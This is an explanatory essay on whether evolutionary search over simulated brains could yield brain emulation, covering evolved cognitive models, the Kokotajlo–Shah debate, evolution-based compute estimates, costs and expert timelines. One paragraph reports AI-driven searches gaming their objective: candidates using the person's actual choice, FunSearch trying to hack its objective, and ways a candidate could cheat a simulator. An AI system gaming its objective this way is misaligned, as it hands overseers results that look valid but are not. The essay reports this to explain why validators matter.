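Lower scores are better, and the evolved models in the table started from a standard one. Starting from an almost empty program gave even better scores for learning (71) and memory (52) but a worse one for planning (241), so existing theory helped the search for a planning model and hindered the other two searches.

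Some of the evolved models also use a different mechanism. The standard model of the learning experiment has separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. The evolved alternative has a single learning rate, but an option's value fades while the person isn't choosing it. It predicts that people will be slower to return to an option the longer they have ignored it, which experimenters can check.

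The system included a validator that rejected programs for breaking basic rules, such as by using the choice they were supposed to predict. When Kwon and colleagues removed it, along with a step that pruned redundant parameters, the average planning score appeared to improve, falling from 221 to 158, but varied widely between runs. Nearly 18% of the accepted candidates gave random outputs, and 2.5% used the person's actual choice. GeCCo, which had no such validator, produced a valid final model in only three of five runs on each experiment. A researcher who worked on FunSearch likewise noted in *AI Finds A Way* that FunSearch had tried to hack its objective.

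A search over brain-region designs would need similar protection. A candidate region could score well by reading the correct answer from a badly built simulator, or by copying the recorded input to the output instead of doing the real region's computation. Validators can block the tricks people foresee, and DisCo's rules were fairly easy to write because a person can't know the future.

These programs model choices with a handful of parameters and no neurons, so they could fit a person's decisions perfectly without showing which cells make them. But the method would also work for parts of the brain that modellers can describe in a few lines of code, such as a plasticity rule. A language model trained on the neuroscience literature could propose rules that are at least plausible, and the search could test each one against recordings of how real synapses change.

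## Could such a search supply the missing software within decades?

The answer depends on whether the goal is a capable system, which only has to perform useful tasks by any mechanism, or a faithful emulation, which has to work the way the original brain does. Kokotajlo proposed Neuromorph as a way to get a capable system, but the missing software matters most to people who want a faithful emulation.

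### Kokotajlo's odds and Shah's doubts

Kokotajlo gave Neuromorph a better than even chance of working in an imaginary world where computers had become a trillion times faster, but had little confidence in that figure. It was not a forecast for any real date. Kokotajlo also thought Neuromorph the least promising of the five projects in the thought experiment. Kokotajlo initially gave a 90% chance that something in that world would produce transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and lowered the estimate to 80% after readers' criticisms.

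Kokotajlo expected that after a few generations, the simulated brains would play games and predict text about as well as ordinary artificial networks of the same size, though with many glitches. Further selection would improve them. He thought the final system would probably not be smarter than a human but could still be transformative because it would be faster and cheaper.

Shah expected the project to get stuck on details that the proposal had left open, and gave several examples:

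- How should the neurons connect? Is a random network with the right average number of connections good enough?
- Which neurons receive the input, and how do they connect to the rest?
- Which hormones and other influences from the body does the simulation need, and what sets their levels?
- Does making a new candidate require simulating how DNA builds a brain?
- Should the brain resemble a baby's or an adult's?

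Shah thought the modellers would get gibberish forever if they simply picked an answer to each question, and would run out of computing power if they searched over all the possible answers. Shah did not claim that any particular one of these problems would be fatal, and said that good answers to all of them would make little difference. The underlying argument was that complicated projects contain some very hard details, which people find only by attempting the project.

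Better scans would help with some items on the list. A complete connectome would show how the neurons connect, and scanning an adult would remove the need to simulate development. Hormones are harder, because their levels depend on organs outside the brain. Shah's general argument is hard to refute without building a working emulation, and the field's history supports it. Dalrymple was 99.8% confident that there would be a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system by 2020, but nobody has one yet.

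Kokotajlo replied that a failed Neuromorph would more likely perform like an ordinary artificial network than produce gibberish, because neural networks are said to "want to work". The saying comes from networks trained by gradient descent, where one part can adjust to compensate for a mistake in another. A spiking network with poorly chosen parameters can fall silent, as Izhikevich and Edelman's simulated cortex did. If the search were free to turn the simulated brain into an ordinary artificial network, Kokotajlo would probably be right that it could learn something useful, but its success would then owe little to the brain scan.

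### Why hasn't a search produced a worm?

Shah's most concrete objection was that the same method should already have worked on *C. elegans*, since a search over 10,000 simulated worms would have cost only about $3 in 2021.

Kokotajlo suggested that researchers might not have tried such a search because they wanted to get the worm right and not "merely make it work". A model with arbitrary settings that crawled like a worm would teach them nothing about worms. Shah pointed out that Suzuki and colleagues had run a search of this kind in 2005, using a genetic algorithm, though presumably with much less computing.

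Kokotajlo also set a low bar for success: a network of 302 neurons that can wriggle along, move towards food and avoid damage. BAAIWorm has since come close with 136 neurons, after its builders fitted its connections to recordings. So fitting the unknown values can produce simple innate behaviour. But BAAIWorm can't learn, and the searches on worms have not included a plasticity rule, the part of the missing software Neuromorph would need most.

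Kokotajlo also replied that worms are harder to simulate per neuron than humans. Every worm has the same 302 neurons, so its genes could give each one individual instructions. The worm's genome has about 100 million base pairs, or 200 million bits, which is more than 600,000 bits per neuron. The human genome has six billion bits for 86 billion neurons, or about 0.07 bits each, so human genes can't specify each neuron individually and must rely on general rules that apply to huge numbers of cells.

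Shah was not persuaded, because most of a worm's DNA might have nothing to do with its brain, or might mainly determine the number and shape of its neurons, which researchers already know. Human DNA might instead encode assumptions about the world that modellers don't know how to include.

Kokotajlo guessed that the worm might be 100 or perhaps 1,000 times harder per neuron than a human. That is probably right, but even at 1,000 times the price, Shah's search would have cost only $3,000. The total number of unknowns matters more to a search than the difficulty per neuron. Suppose each kind of neuron has 20 unknown properties. A worm whose 302 neurons are all different then has 6,040 unknowns, while a human brain with 3,000 kinds of neuron has 60,000, before counting the rules for how they connect. Each simulated second of the human brain also takes about 300 million times as much computing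 as one of the worm.

The fly results fit Kokotajlo's claim better. Shiu and colleagues' model predicted feeding well even though all its neurons had identical properties, whereas synapse counts predicted the worm's activity badly. One would expect this difference if larger brains depended more on general rules. But this is weak evidence, because the fly model's tests were easier and fly neurons fire pulses, which are simpler to model.

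### What would more computing buy?

A reviewer of Kokotajlo's post complained that its examples list inputs and leave readers to imagine the outcomes. One of the post's other projects would evolve large teams of language models for 50,000 generations. The reviewer calculated that the budget for training GPT-3 would pay for a smaller version with about 1,600 generations, and asked what 1,600 would be too few to achieve. Without some link between generations and abilities, readers can't use a number like 50,000 to predict what the project would produce.

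Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued for the outcomes in the post in more detail, but said he lacked time and was somewhat reluctant to publish designs for powerful AI. He wrote the post mainly to get people to say how likely they thought success was with that much computing.

The reviewer's objection also applies to Neuromorph. Developers of language models can plot how prediction errors fall with more computing, and extend the curve. No such curve exists for evolved brains. Researchers could start one cheaply by running searches of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 generations on the worm and the fly, and measuring how well the best candidates learn.

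Counting bits gives a rough limit on what such a search can find. Picking one winner out of 100,000 candidates provides at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, of information about what works. Over Neuromorph's 100,000 generations, this adds up to about 1.7 million bits, which could set tens of thousands of parameters quite precisely. But it is less than 1% of Kurzweil's 25-million-byte estimate for the brain's design, so most of the design would have to come from the scan.

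A search that combines several good candidates can gain more information. But even a complete ranking of 100,000 candidates contains only about 1.5 million bits, which adds up to about 150 billion over the whole search. The human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, so a search that uses only rankings couldn't determine even one bit per synapse, whatever score it used. It might find a plasticity rule that all the synapses share, but it couldn't recover a person's memories if the scan had missed them.

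Nathan Helm-Burger, a former neuroscientist, was much more optimistic than Kokotajlo about copying the brain. In a later post, Helm-Burger gave a 95% chance that Blue Brain's model of rat cortex, scaled up with a trillion times more computing power, would become a general intelligence. Helm-Burger reasoned that the Blue Brain team had included every detail that might matter even slightly, so it had probably included whatever makes human brains intelligent. The post proposed simulating half a human neocortex, about 13 billion neurons, because children who lose a hemisphere can recover nearly normal abilities.

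Shah predicted that this would not produce general intelligence. Kokotajlo was not convinced either and asked how it might fail. Helm-Burger had not yet thought that through in detail.

The 95% figure is hard to justify. Blue Brain's 2015 circuit had no plasticity or neuromodulation. The project later built a version with plastic synapses, but even a large simulated piece of cortex would lack the hypothalamus and brainstem, which in Byrnes's account supply its goals. A child who has lost a hemisphere still has those structures, a body, and a remaining hemisphere that evolution and experience have already shaped. Such cases are evidence that half of a working brain can be enough, but not that Blue Brain's rules would produce one.

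Helm-Burger gave a similar project with simpler spiking neurons only about a 5% chance of success, even with the extra computing. Simulating 13 billion of these neurons for 15 simulated years would take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or ten times that to allow for details the model leaves out. A large AI company could afford that in 2026, so trying it doesn't require a trillionfold increase in computing.

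### Does evolution's success show that a search can work?

Blind evolution produced human intelligence, which seems to show that an artificial search could do it too. Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP is for a search that has to repeat everything evolution did. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that an average one had roughly the brainpower of a roundworm, for a combined 10^25 FLOP/s. Over a billion years, rounded to 10^16 seconds, the total is

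10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 s = 10^41 FLOP

This allows each worm only 10^4 FLOP/s. The detailed neuron model that Kokotajlo used needs 3.6 × 10^8 FLOP/s per worm, which would make the total 36,000 times higher. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* revises the upper bound to 1.79 × 10^40 FLOP, a small change by comparison. Sempere's concern is that Cotra counted only the brains, although the simulated animals would also need an environment.

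Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, counted neurons instead of animals. They estimated that about 10^25 neurons are alive at any time, roughly a tenth of them in insects. Simulating a billion years of all this neural activity in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s, depending on the neuron model, although the inputs they list put the lower end nearer 10^34. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and they calculated that even another century of Moore's law would not close the gap.

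An engineer could skip some of evolution's work. Much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune systems, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. Selection can also work against intelligence, because larger brains use energy and take longer to mature. Shulman and Bostrom thought a search without these inefficiencies might need 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude less computing, but they had no good way of choosing between those figures. With that much uncertainty, the argument from evolution can't provide a useful date for when such a search could succeed.

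They also raised a more basic problem, called an observer selection effect. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The few civilisations that exist would still find that evolution had succeeded on their planet, just as they would if it succeeded nearly everywhere. We might therefore be unable to infer anything from our own existence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

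Philosophers disagree about how to reason here. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers in some group, such as evolved intelligent beings. All of these beings find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether that was easy or hard, so the observation favours neither possibility. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour theories in which more observers exist. In the example, this makes easy evolution up to 10^1000 times more likely than it seemed, enough to overwhelm almost any evidence against it. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little data.

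Animals outside our line of descent provide evidence that doesn't depend on settling this. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use separately from us, and crows and elephants also evolved intelligence independently of primates. So evolution did not need extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to a fairly intelligent animal. But all these animals inherited their neurons from the same ancestor, so the origin of neurons could still have been very unlikely. And the step from a crow's intelligence to a human's has happened only once.

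Neuromorph avoids part of the selection problem because it copies the brain's anatomy, including the results of any unlikely steps in its evolution. The problem returns if one of those steps produced something a scan doesn't show, such as a rare and effective learning rule. A search would then have to find that rule again, and we wouldn't know how lucky evolution had been to find it.

### What would it cost?

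Kokotajlo's full search would need about 3 × 10^34 FLOP, some 30 million times as much as the largest training runs of 2026, which use roughly 10^27 FLOP. If the largest runs kept growing about 4.5-fold a year, they would reach that size in 11 years, but that growth depends on rising budgets. If spending stayed constant and the price of computing halved every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, reaching that size would take 62 years.

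The cost of smaller searches is easier to estimate. Schons estimates that simulating a mouse brain with the simplest neurons takes about 20 graphics chips (GPUs), and a human brain about 20,000. A fly-sized nervous system fits on one GPU. The table gives the cost of running 10,000 candidates for a month each, assuming real-time speed and a rental price of $2 per GPU per hour.

| Brain | GPUs per candidate | Cost of the search |
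| --- | --- | --- |
| Fly | 1 | $15 million |
| Mouse | 20 | $290 million |
| Human | 20,000 | $290 billion |

Giving each human brain a full year to learn would raise the last figure to $3.5 trillion. The fly search is affordable now, and the mouse search would cost less than many scientific projects.

But a search for a faithful emulation also needs data from real brains to compare its candidates with. Zanichelli and colleagues call today's brain models "severely data-constrained". According to Schons, microscopes can now record about a million cells 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Recording every human neuron 200 times a second would take 17 trillion measurements a second. Schons expects whole-brain recording at single-cell resolution to remain infeasible in mammals for now. More computing can't make up for the missing data, because different designs can match the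 same limited recordings.

Mapping costs have fallen much faster. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100. To map a whole brain for around $1 billion, researchers would have to get this down to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. Schons's estimates for the main species assume that software will soon do nearly all the proofreading:

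| Brain | Cost of mapping | Cost of a first good emulation | Earliest likely date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fly or larval zebrafish | A few hundred thousand dollars for another fly | About $100 million | 2029 to 2034 |
| Mouse | Low hundreds of millions | About $1 billion | 2030s |
| Human | About $100 billion | Tens of billions | Late 2040s |

The estimated cost of emulating a human brain is lower than that of mapping one because the mapping figure extrapolates from today's equipment prices. Schons must therefore expect mapping to get much cheaper by the 2040s. The estimates are also very uncertain. The mouse emulation could cost ten times as much and take ten years longer, and the human one could take another 20 to 50 years. Estimates vary even for small brains, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the cost of an emulation project in the low hundreds of millions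 of dollars.

### How long do experts expect emulation to take?

Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) contains the most detailed probability forecast. His program generated 100,000 possible futures, drawing random values for the level of detail an emulation needs, the budget, the growth of computing power, and the time researchers need to develop scanning and to turn scans into working models. In each future, emulation arrived once enough computing power was affordable and researchers could both scan a brain and turn the scan into a working model.

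If emulation is possible at all, it has a 50% chance of arriving by 2064, according to the model. The chance is 25% by 2053 and 75% by 2080, but only 2.4% before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be ready in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Sandberg warned that the result mostly combines his own guesses. He found the neuroscience, which covers most of the missing software, hardest to estimate and gave it a spread of 30 years. He also capped the computing budget at $1 billion, which is small by the standards of AI in 2026. A larger budget would make the hardware available sooner and leave neuroscience as the last obstacle in more cases, consistent with the more recent view that data is the bottleneck. Eric Mandelbaum's *Everything and More* questions the forecast on philosophical grounds, arguing that the route to emulation is much less clear if minds depend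 on neurochemical details as well as wiring.

The Allen Institute wrote in May 2026 that human brain emulation was "likely a few decades away" and that emulating a fly or zebrafish brain was possible in three to eight years. This isn't independent support for Schons's dates, because the article was about the 2025 report and quoted two of the report's authors, including Schons.

Other neuroscientists expect a much longer wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Steve Potter* (2015), Potter, a neuroengineer at Georgia Tech, predicted that a robot butler able to convince people it was human would take more than a hundred years, because the brain is much more complex than Kurzweil seemed to believe. But a robot butler doesn't have to be an emulation, and AI systems learned to hold humanlike conversations within a decade of his forecast, without anyone first understanding that complexity. A neuroscientist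 quoted in Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* (2025) "would be shocked" if mind uploading worked within 100 years, partly because an uploaded brain would need a simulated body and senses, but thought it might work within 200. That forecast is about copying a person, which Schons treats as a further and more speculative step than a generic emulation.

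At the other extreme, Eon Systems planned in March 2026 to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Twenty GPUs could run a simple model of that size, but nobody has a mouse connectome to put in it. Schons thinks new methods could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, and a programme of the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan only a thirtieth of one by 2028. Eon could build a mouse-sized simulation on schedule by estimating most of the wiring, as the builders of the cortex models did, but a faithful emulation by then is very unlikely. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, co-wrote the 2025 report, whose web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, discloses that he holds equity in the company.

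### What recent AI progress has changed

When Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, it was reasonable to ask whether general intelligence required copying parts of the brain. By late 2026, networks trained on text, images and code could hold conversations, write large programs and prove new mathematical theorems, and their developers had built them without copying a brain. Cotra's report put human-level AI in the 2050s, but Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that this date no longer seems plausible. Most current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

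This progress supports Kokotajlo's general view that large amounts of computing and fairly simple methods can produce very capable systems. But it also removes most of the reason to run Neuromorph, because a company that wants a capable system no longer needs the missing software. If a search over brain designs produced something that worked like an ordinary trained network, its makers could have trained such a network directly for far less.

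An emulation would probably be an expensive worker too. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, estimates that running one human brain in real time would take about 20,000 high-end GPUs and cost $40,000 an hour. That is 200 times the pay of a senior professional, and a far larger multiple of what AI systems cost. Its author prepared many of the figures with an AI model's help and describes them as rough, but only an error of several orders of magnitude would change the comparison. People might still want emulations for medical research or to preserve a particular person, because a capable imitation isn't good enough for these purposes.

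AI could bring a faithful emulation closer by speeding up the research. Google's PATHFINDER software has already cut the human work of proofreading connectomes by a factor of about 80. Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across the whole project, because researchers still have to prepare tissue, grow cells and test animals, and chemistry and physics limit how fast they can do that. But if these physical steps took up 20% of a 25-year project and AI did everything else 100 times faster, the project would take about five years. Even with that limit, the speed-up would change the forecasts a great deal.

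The 2026 memo considers what would happen if AI did all the intellectual work. Its author expects human-level AI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and human brain emulation only afterwards. Even then, scientists or robots would have to test the method on mice, and scanning a human brain within a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, which nobody yet makes in such numbers. The memo estimates that emulation would take at least six months from the arrival of such AI if nearly everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year, with around $10 billion of equipment. This is different from Schons's estimate of the late 2040s mainly because the memo assumes AI does more of the work.

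The memo's author considers the rules by which neurons change over hours and days to be the critical uncertainty. Small errors in these rules might produce a brain that thinks clearly for a few minutes but gradually changes personality, as if from long-term drug use. Researchers could study the rules by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them, and measuring the molecular changes. A million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many would be needed. The neurons take one to three months to mature, however good the AI is.

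Evolutionary search could be very useful here. A program could propose thousands of plasticity rules and score each on how well it predicts the changes in the neurons in the dishes. Testing a rule this way would take a tiny fraction of the computing needed to run a whole brain for a year, and a poor score would show that the rule itself was wrong. Researchers would also have to check the rules against animals that learn, because neurons in a living brain receive much more complicated signals than neurons in a dish.
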